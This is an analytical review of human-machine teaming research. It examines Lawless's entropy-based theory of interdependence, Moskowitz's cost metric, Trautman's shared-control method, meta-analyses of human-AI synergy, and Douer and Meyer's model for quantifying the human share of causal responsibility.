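Non-factorability alone does not require quantum theory. If the rescuer and the drone always search opposite sides and each goes left half the time, multiplying their separate probabilities gives a one-in-four chance that both go left. An ordinary table of joint probabilities captures their dependence by recording the correct value, zero. To show that a crew was quantum-like in a stronger sense, researchers would need observations that no such table could reproduce.

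### Evidence from firms, countries and mergers

In 2020 Lawless wrote that the theory had so far passed every test. Most of the evidence concerns redundant workers. Lawless (2022), in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, reports that Exxon produced about as much oil in 2018 as the Chinese firm Sinopec, with one eighth as many employees. He found more redundancy among oil firms in authoritarian countries and linked it to corruption. He also reports a similar result for the world's leading militaries.

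A count of employees is a weak measure of redundancy. A firm that hires contractors needs fewer employees for the same output, and a government may use its oil company to provide jobs. In that case, politics could account for both the extra workers and the corruption, whatever happens inside the teams. Many employees of an oil company also never affect one another's work, so the company is not a single team.

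A smaller test used share prices during the oil shock of March 2020. Lawless took the five US oil firms shown in a *Wall Street Journal* chart and compared each firm's fall since the start of the year with its fall on the day of the shock. He adjusted the figures for revenue per employee, his measure of redundancy, and found an R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The sample is tiny, and the fall since January already includes the fall on the day of the shock, so the two would tend to be correlated even if redundancy had no effect.

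The prediction about redundancy drew on evidence as well as equations. Lawless says it followed from two findings in Cummings's study of 500 science teams: the best teams were highly interdependent, and interdisciplinary teams were the least productive. The second finding is awkward for a theory that favours members with different, complementary roles. Lawless suggests that some teams add unneeded members from other disciplines to win funding. That may be true, but unless researchers decide beforehand which members are necessary, they can call a specialist complementary if the team succeeds and redundant if it fails.

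The evidence on education has a similar weakness. In United Nations data for the Middle East and North Africa, including Israel, Lawless found that countries with more schooling produced more patents. He says he predicted this association. But richer countries can afford more schools and more research, and a comparison between countries does not show how the members of any team depend on one another.

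An earlier study for the US Air Force found no such benefit from education. Fighter pilots' scores on a test of combat knowledge did not predict who won in the air, but the amount of specialised flight training did. According to Lawless, the Air Force educators who had paid for the study disliked the result and repeated the study with questions that favoured education, but got the same result. He says this differs from the patent data because book knowledge and physical skill are independent. This is plausible, but the theory was applied to the result after the fact, and the pilots flew single-seat aircraft, so the study measured individuals rather than teams.

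Lawless contrasts AOL's purchase of Time Warner in 2001, which almost doubled AOL's size and soon failed, with Apple's frequent purchases of much smaller firms. He infers that AOL could not reduce the entropy of its new structure, but he did not measure that entropy before or after the merger. If failure is the only sign that entropy rose, the theory can't have predicted the failure. The small size of Apple's purchases relative to Apple could also explain their success without entropy. Lawless cites a review that found two thirds of mergers unsuccessful, so predicting that every merger would fail would have been right more often than not.

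One case in Lawless's 2020 paper involves people and machines. In 2017 and 2018, BMW's teams of workers and robots did well, while Tesla's heavily automated factory missed its production targets and the company replaced many robots with people. Tesla's robots later improved, and production rose. The case supports the idea that a machine needs to alert people to what it can't see, which was the trouble at Tesla. It does not test the equations, because Lawless reports no entropy for either factory.

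### Testing the inequalities on two members

The equations face a more basic objection, which does not depend on the quality of the data. Suppose that the rescuer and the drone each search the left side of the street half the time and the right side the other half. Each then has a Shannon entropy of 1 bit, and the sum is always 2. Their joint entropy depends on how their choices are related:

| How the pair searches | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy |
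|---|---|---|
| Each chooses independently | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| They take opposite sides nine times in ten | 2 bits | 1.47 bits |
| They always take opposite sides | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| They always take the same side | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The joint entropy equals the sum if the two choose independently, and otherwise lies below it. The same is true for any probabilities, because

S(A,B) = S(A) + S(B) − I(A;B)

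where I is the mutual information. This can't be negative, since learning what one member did can't, on average, make the other's choice more uncertain. By adding members one at a time, one can extend the result to a team of any size.

The inequality for the ground state therefore holds for every group, including quarrelling crews and complete strangers. The inequality for the excited state, which Lawless writes with "at or above", holds only when the members are completely independent. If it used "greater than" instead, it would hold for no group. Complete independence fits part of his description of the excited state, but not the part about conflict. Two people who quarrel by always doing the opposite of each other are highly dependent, and their joint entropy is low.

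A large gap between the joint entropy and the sum of the individual entropies doesn't identify a good team either. The pair that always takes opposite sides and the pair that always takes the same side both have a joint entropy of 1 bit, but only the first pair searches the whole street.

Lawless represents independent agents in Shannon's theory with another inequality, S(A,B) ≥ S(A), S(B), and contrasts it with the inequality for the ground state. But both can hold at once. A coin and its faithful copy satisfy both inequalities, although the copy depends completely on the coin, because their joint entropy is 1 bit, which is no less than the entropy of either and no more than the sum of the two.

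### Could another entropy save the distinction?

Lawless could reply that his S is a different entropy, since he says that interdependence is more than Shannon information. Von Neumann entropy, the quantum version, would suit his comparison with entanglement. An entangled pair can have a joint entropy of 0 even though each particle has an entropy of 1 bit. Ordinary records of a crew can't behave this way, because a complete log of what the crew did also includes what each member did. Even for quantum systems, the joint entropy never exceeds the sum of the parts' entropies, so the strict form of the excited state remains impossible.

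Rényi entropies, which give different weight to likely and unlikely outcomes, do allow a team's joint entropy to exceed the sum of its members' entropies. One of them is −log₂ Σ p². Suppose two operators are each off duty 20 percent of the time but never both at once, so both are on duty 60 percent of the time. By this formula, their joint entropy is 1.18 bits, while their individual entropies add up to 1.11 bits. The pair would count as excited, even though they are covering for each other, which is what a good crew should do.

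Tsallis entropies come closer to what Lawless wants. With their adjustable parameter set to 0, the entropy is the number of possible outcomes minus one. Two unrelated coins then have a joint entropy of 3, while their separate entropies add up to 2. A coin and its copy have a joint entropy of 1 and the same sum. The joint entropy is therefore above the sum for independent members and below it for dependent ones. But with the parameter set to 2, the joint entropy of the unrelated coins also falls below the sum. Anyone using this measure would have to justify the choice of parameter before looking at the teams. Otherwise, they could pick the value that gave the desired answer.

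A more promising approach keeps Shannon entropy but compares the team with the same people working apart. Suppose two operators each follow a steady routine when alone, with an entropy of 0.5 bits each. When they work together they interrupt each other, and their joint entropy is 1.6 bits. This exceeds the 1-bit sum of their separate entropies without violating any theorem, because those entropies were measured when they worked alone. Lawless hints at such a comparison when he contrasts a team of scientists with the same scientists working independently. An experiment could then refute the inequalities. Showing that higher entropy is worse would still take a separate argument, since people may also vary their behaviour more in a team because they are responding to each other.

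### Measuring structure in a real crew

To apply any of these formulas, a researcher must first decide what to record. For a drone crew of three, a record that shows only who is sending a message has an entropy of at most 1.58 bits. If it also distinguishes eight kinds of message, the maximum is 4.58 bits. The choice of what to record might therefore change the structural entropy and C, even when the crew stays the same. Lawless calls the trade-off a metric but gives C no value or unit.

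Measuring physical entropy would avoid having to choose categories, but it would mostly capture body heat rather than interdependence. Three people sitting at their desks give off roughly 300 watts whether they cooperate or argue.

Researchers would also have to separate structure from performance. When the navigator sends the pilot an altitude, the message both helps hold the team together and forms part of the task. A fair test would fix the categories in advance, calculate both uncertainties for many crews, and check whether their product stayed roughly constant. A reviewer of the 2019 paper asked for an explanation of the symbols, and Lawless added one, but C needs a measuring procedure as well as a definition.

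Low entropy in a crew's coordination also does not always indicate good fit. In experiments by Cooke's group, crews with a synthetic pilot had rigid coordination and overcame fewer roadblocks than crews with an expert pilot. If a researcher treated the entropy of their communication as structural entropy, the rigid crews would look better fitted than they were. Lawless could answer that structure should stay orderly while the team's work varies, but he would need a rule for distinguishing structure from work in the data.

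### Finding the member who failed

Lawless and Moskowitz quote the National Academies' statement that a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". Lawless treats this as support for his theory. If the Academies are right, there may be no fair way to divide the credit among the members. For example, when a rescue succeeds only because the drone finds a survivor and the rescuer digs them out, it makes little sense to say that each did half.

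Researchers can sometimes tell which member failed even when they can't divide the team's overall performance into shares. If the drone reports the wrong street, the error will appear in the log, even though the rescue depended on both members. In a simulator, researchers could correct the report and run the mission again to see whether the rescue succeeds. Sometimes the fault belongs to the pair. If the rescuer and the drone both search the left side without having agreed on a plan, either could have prevented the mistake by searching the right side. But if the plan assigned the right side to the drone, the drone made the mistake, so clear roles can help researchers identify individual failures.

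Lawless needs this weaker reading too. He wants teams to replace members who perform badly, and he wants a machine to take control from a pilot who loses consciousness. Both require a person or machine to recognise that a particular member is failing. His method of trial and error offers one way to do this, by replacing one member, keeping the others, and seeing whether the team improves. This shows what difference the replacement made, though not each member's share of the result. In an emergency there is no time for such trials, so the machine would have to rely on more direct signs, such as a pilot who no longer responds.

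### Field and laboratory

Lawless would expect many of these tests to fail in a laboratory. He argues that experiments restrict people's choices and remove the competition and uncertainty that put a team under stress. A static test can't show whether a new member fits, because that becomes clear only when the team has to perform. He also cites the National Academies' call for research under the conditions where the machines will operate.

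He also complains that social scientists prefer data in which each observation is independent of the rest. They may even remove the effects of interdependence statistically, although a science of teams should explain those effects. He blames this focus on individuals for several well-known failures to reproduce findings in psychology.

The complaint is fair if researchers treat the three members of a crew as independent. But they can treat each crew as one observation, so that the crews can be independent of one another while the members of each crew remain interdependent. Cooke's experiments with drone crews do this, and Lawless acknowledges that Cooke's group has studied interdependence in the laboratory for two decades.

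The case for fieldwork is stronger on realism, since a student who loses a simulated drone risks much less than a pilot in bad weather. But Lawless's field evidence consists mainly of comparisons between firms or countries that differ in many ways. Field experiments could keep the realism and remove some of these differences. For example, a rescue service could randomly assign a spare member to half its crews during exercises, then compare how many survivors the crews find with and without the spare, both on ordinary missions and when someone drops out. This would test the prediction about redundancy without measuring C.

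## When a team does better than its best member

Lawless judges a team by its structure, but a more direct test is to compare its results with what its members achieve alone. Suppose an engineer finds the cause of a fault in 70 percent of cases, a diagnostic program finds it in 80 percent, and the two together find it in 75 percent. Researchers call the engineer's improvement human augmentation. The pair still lacks synergy, which requires a team to do better than its best member, because the program finds more causes alone.

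### Skill and interdependence as a random walk

In *A Cost Metric for Team Efficiency* (2022), Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who has also written with Lawless, asks whether a team gains more from skill or from interdependence. He models the team's progress towards the right answer as a random walk along a line. The walk starts at Z, and the team succeeds if it reaches A before 0. The drift, μ, is the team's average speed towards A and represents skill. The spread, σ, is how much the team wanders, and Moskowitz takes a low σ to mean high interdependence. His example is a restaurant kitchen, where skilled cooks who ignore each other serve dessert before the main course, and unskilled cooks who work closely together serve bad food efficiently.

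The chance of success is

(1 − exp(−2μZ/σ²)) / (1 − exp(−2μA/σ²))

or simply Z/A if μ is 0. For a team with A = 1, Z = 0.6, μ = 1.5 and σ = 3, this gives 0.181/0.283, or about 0.64. A team with no skill at all would succeed with probability 0.6, because it starts closer to A than to 0. Skill adds only four percentage points here because the team wanders so much.

For a given start and goal, the chance of success depends only on μ/σ², so halving σ helps as much as quadrupling μ. Moskowitz doesn't compare teams with their members, but the formula allows that comparison. An expert working alone with μ = 1.5 and σ = 1 succeeds 88 percent of the time. A team with twice the expert's skill (μ = 3) but σ = 3 succeeds only 68 percent of the time.

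To compare investments, Moskowitz puts a price on changing each quantity. The square of the cost of a small change is dμ² + dσ²/σ², which for larger changes gives

cost = √((μ₁ − μ₀)² + (ln(σ₁/σ₀))²)

Raising μ by 1 always costs 1, and halving σ always costs about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The team in the example could spend a budget of 2 as follows:

| Where the budget goes | μ | σ | Chance of success |
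|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.5 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Skill alone | 3.5 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Interdependence alone | 1.5 | 0.41 | Nearly 1 |

A mixture makes the best use of the budget, with μ at about 2 and σ slightly above 0.41, but the improvement over interdependence alone is tiny.

Interdependence comes out so far ahead of skill because of the assumed cost of lowering σ. The budget can multiply μ by 2.3 or divide σ by 7.4, which divides σ² by 55. If lowering σ cost five times as much, skill would be the slightly better investment. Moskowitz justifies the assumed cost by the shape of the bell curve, which changes more when σ falls from 1 to 0.9 than when it falls from 10 to 9. The curve does behave this way, but that isn't evidence of what it costs to train a crew to work together.

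The ranking also depends on the unit of time. Suppose the figures above are per hour. Per minute, the same team has μ = 0.025 and σ = 0.39, and its chance of success is still 0.64. But spending a budget of 2 on skill alone now raises μ to 2.025, which is 81 times as much skill. This makes success almost certain and beats spending on interdependence alone. To use the metric, a researcher would have to find out what a unit of skill costs relative to a given reduction in σ, and Moskowitz offers no data on this.

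Low σ is also an odd definition of interdependence, because a careful person who works alone makes steady progress without depending on anybody. Steadiness only helps a team heading the right way. If μ is −1.5 in the example, the team still succeeds 56 percent of the time when σ is 3, because random wandering sometimes carries it to A. When σ falls to 0.41, its chance of success drops below one in a thousand. Moskowitz cautions that the model assumes machine-like members and would need adjusting for people.

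### Two safe commands and a collision

The roboticist Pete Trautman wants to explain why human-machine teams often do worse than either member would alone. He argues that this can happen even if the machine works perfectly and knows exactly what the person intends, because the problem is how the team combines its members' decisions. *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming* (Trautman, 2017) proposes that a team should, at a minimum, perform no worse than either of its members.

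A common way to combine two steering commands is linear blending, which takes a weighted average:

team command = K₁ × person's command + K₂ × machine's command, where K₁ + K₂ = 1

Suppose a person in a powered wheelchair steers 30 degrees left to avoid a pillar, while the machine steers 30 degrees right. Either command alone would be safe, but averaging them with equal weights sends the wheelchair straight into the pillar. If the pillar blocks everything within 20 degrees of straight ahead, any weight for the person between one sixth and five sixths causes a collision. With a lower weight, the machine overrides a safe command, and with a higher one, the person gets hardly any help.

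The machine may well have found a path on the left that was almost as good, but only its first choice enters the average. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes a method that keeps the alternatives. It assigns a probability to every path the machine could take, which is higher for safer and more efficient paths, and does the same for the paths the person may have in mind. It then picks the most probable combination, favouring pairs of paths that lie close together.

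In a simplified version of the wheelchair example, the machine gives the right-hand path a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4. The method multiplies each probability by an agreement factor, exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the angle between that path and the person's command, and γ sets how far the machine may depart from what the person wants. When γ is 400, the factor is 1 for the left-hand path and 0.011 for the right-hand path. The left-hand path therefore scores 0.4 and the right-hand path 0.007, so the wheelchair goes left.

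Trautman proves that averaging gives the best answer when the person and the machine each have only one likely path. When either has several, averaging is generally not the best choice for safety, efficiency and agreement taken together.

Giving one member full control avoids averaging but can put the wrong member in charge. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) gives a thought experiment in which a distracted driver looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. A car that hands over control when the driver grabs the wheel will swerve. A guard that ignores unsafe commands would prevent this, but it can leave the car stuck when it has to merge into heavy traffic. The driver may know from eye contact that another driver will let them in, while the machine rates every gap as too risky and overrides the driver. Trautman's method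 keeps the risky paths as unlikely options, so the driver's command can lead it to choose one of them. It has no path into oncoming traffic, so it ignores the jerk of the wheel.

The method's guarantee depends on its model of the person, the machine and their surroundings. If the model leaves out an obstacle, the most probable path may run into it. Someone also has to choose γ, although Trautman criticizes averaging partly because designers pick the weights by rule of thumb. He wants the minimum standard to hold however unreliable the machine is and however poorly it models the person, but no method can achieve that in every case. If the person and the machine disagree, and the team has the same information whichever of them is right, any rule will sometimes follow the wrong one. A team that knows which member is more reliable can at least meet the standard on average by always following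 that member.

Trautman's 2015 paper presents the theory but reports no experiments. The number of possible combinations of intentions was another obstacle, since three likely intentions for the person and four for the robot make 12. *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock* (Trautman, 2017) reduces these to three by dropping combinations in which the person and robot would block each other. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), researchers have since applied Trautman's framework to wheelchair navigation.

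*Assistron* (2026) tested a related probabilistic method on a robot that had to put a grape in a drawer. Assistance generally made the work more efficient than unaided remote control, but averaging could become ineffective when the machine's options conflicted with the user's command. Because the test covered a single task, it supports Trautman's diagnosis more than any general guarantee. Averaging is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which keeps the average and applies a safety constraint to the result.

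### What experiments find

Most experiments with people and AI combine their judgements in a simpler way, with the AI giving its answer and the person deciding. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, of this kind and others, published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

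People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. A small part of that shortfall may come from the comparison itself. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by luck in an experiment, and a team that is just as good as both will seem worse than the higher scorer.

The average combines very different results. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than their better member by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better by 0.19, although with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. Results differed even more depending on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. Teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

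In one study, researchers tested two tasks with the same interface, drew participants from the same pool, and set the AI's accuracy at 73 percent for both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so the team was more accurate than either member alone.

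Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, teams beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better member, by 0.35. Without a few outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

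The second figure is less certain than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In the rest, we can't tell whether the person added anything. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI model that rechecked a sample of 30 papers agreed with 83 percent of the inclusion decisions, though it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. The analysis also lags behind the newest models because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers. A stronger AI is harder for a team to beat, so there is little reason to expect better models alone to close the gap.

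Some experiments find synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly on their own. People working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so the exchange must have helped them in some way other than giving them answers to copy, perhaps by supplying a missing fact or a way to check their reasoning.

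### The dependency ratio

An overall score does not show how much the team owes to the machine. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose to measure this with a dependency ratio:

D = machine's score alone / team's score

They pair it with an index of the team's gain over its better member:

gain = (team's score − better member's score) / better member's score

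In the paper's example, an engineer diagnoses 70 percent of faults correctly, the AI 80 percent, and the two together 92 percent. The gain is 0.12/0.80, or 15 percent, and D is 0.80/0.92, or 0.87. If the team managed only 75 percent, D would be 1.07. A value above 1 therefore means that the team does worse than the machine would alone, not that the person is more than completely dependent on it.

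Di Santi and Florida describe a D between 0.5 and 0.8 as balanced collaboration and one between 0.8 and 1 as dominated by the AI. These labels can be misleading. The people who identified birds have a D of 0.73/0.90, or 0.81, which counts as AI-dominated even though they were more accurate than the AI without its help. Someone who scores 90 percent by ignoring an AI that scores 80 percent gets a D of 0.89. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, no team whose AI is right more than 80 percent of the time can count as balanced.

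The ratio does not measure dependence because it compares two scores without showing who influenced whom. It is still a quick way to check whether a team would do better without its human member. To measure dependence, researchers would have to change the machine's advice and see how the person's answers change.

Di Santi and Florida also want to test people regularly without the AI, to see whether their own skill is declining, which the ratio can't measure. If an engineer's unaided score falls from 70 to 60 percent over a year while the team's score stays at 92, D and the gain stay the same, but the team has become much more vulnerable to a failure of the AI.

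"Measuring human-machine interaction for safe, ethical and explainable teams" tries out its measures in a computer simulation. In the first version, simulated people who used the AI copied its output, and the team did not beat both members under any of the 2,640 combinations of settings. The second version added a bonus that grew with the person's skill and the AI's reliability, and the team beat both members in 556 of 1,215 runs. The first result follows from the rule that people copy the AI, and the second from the bonus. The simulation shows what the measures would register under each assumption, but not which assumption fits real teams.

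### When adding a person helps

A team of a person and a more accurate machine can do better than the machine alone if the two make different errors and the team can tell whose judgement to follow. Suppose the machine is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the person in 70. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 56 cases, only the machine in 24, only the person in 14, and neither in 6. A team that followed the correct member whenever the two disagreed would be right in 94 cases.

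The two disagree in 38 cases. To beat the machine, the team has to follow the right member in more than 24 of them, or 63 percent. If it chooses at random, it gets 19 of them right and reaches a total of 75, which is worse than the machine alone. In general,

team's accuracy = b + q(m + h)

where b is the share of cases in which both are right, m and h are the shares in which only the machine or only the human is right, and q is how often the team follows the right member in those split cases. The team beats the machine if q is greater than m/(m + h).

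If the person gets every case wrong that the machine does, plus ten more, h is 0. Even choosing perfectly between their answers then gives only 80 correct answers, so the person can't help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines may share errors because they rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. A second opinion from someone who learned from the same sources as the machine is less useful than their accuracy suggests.

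The formula also helps explain the two tasks with reviews and birds. Their published accuracies do not reveal how far the errors overlapped, but if the errors were unrelated, the figures would be:

| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where only one member is right | 48% | 36% |
| How often the team must follow the right member to match its better member | 69% | 61% |
| How often it did | 60% | 86% |

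Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would fit these numbers. A habit of favouring one's own answer could explain part of the pattern, because the habit does less harm when one is usually right. But that habit alone could not make a team do better than both its members, as happened with the birds.

People can judge an AI better if they find out afterwards who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that gave people this feedback. AI explanations were associated with synergy in studies that also gave feedback, and with losses in studies that didn't. The studies differ in other ways too, but the pattern makes sense because an explanation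 can sound equally convincing whether or not the answer is right, and feedback lets people learn the difference. Researchers have developed separate measures of appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

A team can also avoid the problem by dividing the work in advance, so that each member does the parts it is better at and nobody has to choose between two complete answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the labour. They caution that this is a correlation, and researchers may divide the labour mainly in tasks that suit it.

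Accuracy counts all errors equally, which can hide a good reason to keep a person in the team. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, one of which would kill someone. A person who reviews the decisions catches that error but introduces five trivial ones. The team's accuracy falls from 98 to 97.6 percent, and its dependency ratio rises just above 1, yet most people would prefer the team. Comparisons between a team and its members must therefore weight errors by the harm they do, especially if the person is there for safety.

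## The human share of causal responsibility

Comparing a team's results with those of its members shows whether the person helps, but not how much the person influenced any given decision. That question becomes urgent after an accident, when someone must decide whether the person with the final say was responsible. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number to measure that person's share of the influence.

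### Kinds of responsibility

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, distinguish four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a job. Causal responsibility is how much a person's choices shaped the outcome. Legal responsibility, or liability, covers what a court can punish a person for or make them pay for. Moral responsibility covers what a person deserves blame or praise for.

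Suppose a factory employs a supervisor to stop a robot arm in an emergency, but the stop button is disconnected and the arm injures someone. The supervisor had role responsibility for preventing the injury but no causal responsibility, because pressing the button would have changed nothing. Whether they deserve moral blame may depend on whether they knew the button was disconnected, and a court might well hold the factory liable instead.

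Researchers call a duty without the power to fulfil it a responsibility-authority double bind. Even an operator with working controls may have little influence, because they can't follow what the machine is doing or because the machine is nearly always right. If the machine then fails, the operator may still take blame that might otherwise fall on the system and its makers. M. C. Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone" in 2016, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers.

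### The Responsibility Quantification model

The model divides a team's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The person, the machine or both can contribute to each stage. For example, when a delivery cart reaches a street crossing, its sensors scan the street while a remote operator watches the video. The software and the operator each estimate whether the crossing is clear. The software then advises "go" or "wait", the operator chooses, and the cart carries out the choice.

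If Z is the action the team carries out, the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine variables) / H(Z)

The human share is the uncertainty (entropy) about the cart's actions that remains once everything the software measured, concluded and recommended is known, divided by the total uncertainty about those actions. The model assumes that the team has no random faults, so the remaining uncertainty can only come from the person. The share is 0 if the machine's variables fully determine the action and 1 if the action is independent of them.

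Suppose the software advises "go" at half the crossings, and the operator departs from its advice 5 percent of the time, equally often in each direction. The cart then goes half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the advice is the only machine variable, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | advice) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29, although they changed only one action in 20.

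### A coin flipper and a careful checker

An operator who ignores the street and flips a coin at every crossing scores 1, because the advice doesn't help predict the cart's actions. Operators score 0 if they study the street each time and always independently reach the same conclusion as the software, if they approve everything without looking, or if they always do the opposite of the advice.

The score also does not depend on whether the operator is right to overrule the software. An operator who overrules good advice at 20 of 400 crossings gets the same 0.29 as one who overrules bad advice at 20 of 400. If an operator catches every error, the score depends only on how often the software is wrong. When the software's error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, that operator's score falls from 0.29 to 0.08, even though they are just as vigilant.

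Information that both the human and the machine hold counts towards the machine's share. If the operator always makes the cart wait when it rains, and the software records rain but takes no account of it, the software's records are enough to predict these interventions, so they add nothing to the operator's share. If the software had no rain sensor, the same interventions would raise the operator's share.

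The human share therefore measures how unpredictable the team's actions remain to someone who knows the machine's side. It doesn't measure the operator's attention, skill or ability to stop an error that hasn't happened yet. Distinguishing an operator who checks carefully from one who approves everything would still require planting a fault.

The score also doesn't split responsibility into a human share and a machine share, although Douer and Meyer present it as a way to divide causal responsibility between people and machines. In the example, the remaining 0.71 is not the software's share. Reversing the formula, to measure the uncertainty left once the operator's choice is known, gives the software a unique share of 0, because the cart always does what the operator chooses. The 0.71 is the part of the outcome that one could predict from either member's record, so a court couldn't use the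 score to charge the operator with 29 percent of the damages.

### A weapon with a person in control

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or not. A person sees the classification, makes their own observation and decides whether to attack. In the main example, one object in five is a target.

The analysis uses signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell two overlapping categories apart. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average target and the average non-target, in standard deviations. When targets and non-targets are equally common and both kinds of mistake matter equally, an observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69 percent of the time, and one with a d′ of 2.3 about 87 percent.

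When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the human share falls below 20 percent. When it is more than three times the person's, the share is close to 0, even though the person can overrule every classification. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because poor advice gives the person little reason to change their mind.

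Differences in values can raise the share again. Designers who fear missing a target more than the operator does might set the machine to classify something as a target on much weaker evidence than the operator would require. The operator then has good reason to discount the machine's advice, even when it is accurate, because it reflects the designers' priorities. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, the human share is under 10 percent if both require similar evidence, but between 40 and 50 percent if their requirements differ by a factor of more than ten.

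Whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop makes no difference in the model, because in both cases the operator receives the same information and the operator's choice determines the outcome. This holds only if the operator always chooses in time, so it fails if the operator falls asleep.

The other assumptions are also demanding. The system's statistics must stay stable, which rules out learning, fatigue and an enemy who changes tactics. The operator must know exactly how accurate the machine is, combine the evidence perfectly and have unlimited time. The two observations must be independent of each other for any given object, as they might be if one is optical and the other electromagnetic.

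Under these assumptions, good judgement produces a low human share, since a rational person defers to a much better machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a person in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their analysis shows that a person can have the final say and still have little influence. But a low share doesn't mean the person is useless, because the share averages over all decisions and ignores how much each one matters. In the balanced example with the cart, an operator who overrules one decision in 1,000 has a share of about 0.01, even if the overruled decision would have killed someone.

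### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Real operators are less rational than those in the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played the part of a factory inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Forty percent of the items were defective, and these tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's result for the item, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

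For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that even an ideal inspector would be right only 69 percent of the time without help. For the other half, the figure was 87 percent. Every student worked with two systems, one 69 percent accurate and the other 87 percent, and judged 100 items with each. The first 50 were mainly for practice.

The theoretical share is the model's prediction for a perfectly rational inspector. Douer and Meyer calculated the measured share from the students' choices. They measured felt responsibility by averaging each student's three answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much the student had contributed and how little the student had relied on the system.

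| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The gap was largest when weaker students worked with the better system. They overestimated their own judgement and adjusted it to the light only about half as much as they should have. They would have made better decisions by following the light and ignoring the rectangles. They therefore had more causal responsibility but did worse work, which is a reason not to treat a high human share as a goal in itself.

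In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder version of the task with two systems of equal sensitivity. One was tuned to give mistakes the same weight as the students did. The other hardly ever missed a defect but flagged 65 percent of the good items. The model predicted a human share of responsibility of 12 percent with the first system and 73 percent with the second, and the measured shares were 43 and 85 percent. As predicted, the students relied much less on the second system, which was tuned to different priorities.

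Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between the average theoretical and measured shares was 0.98. The model therefore predicts well which arrangements give people more influence, but this doesn't show that the predicted amounts are right. A correlation can be almost perfect even when one prediction is 12 percent and the measured share is 46. The task was also very different from a weapon operator's, since participants had little at stake and up to 30 seconds to look at each rectangle.

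Felt responsibility also correlated with the measured share at 0.94. Further analysis suggested that students based this feeling mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on their actual contribution.

None of the three questions behind this rating used the word "responsible". A separate question asked whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weaker students with the better system gave this an average rating of 4.3, but rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, but they fit the distinction between role and causal responsibility, under which people may hold someone responsible for a result even if that person contributed little to it.

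### Judging a single decision

An average share of responsibility doesn't show who was responsible for a single event. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether ignoring such a warning is always a fault, since these systems produce many false alarms. They propose two further measures for single decisions.

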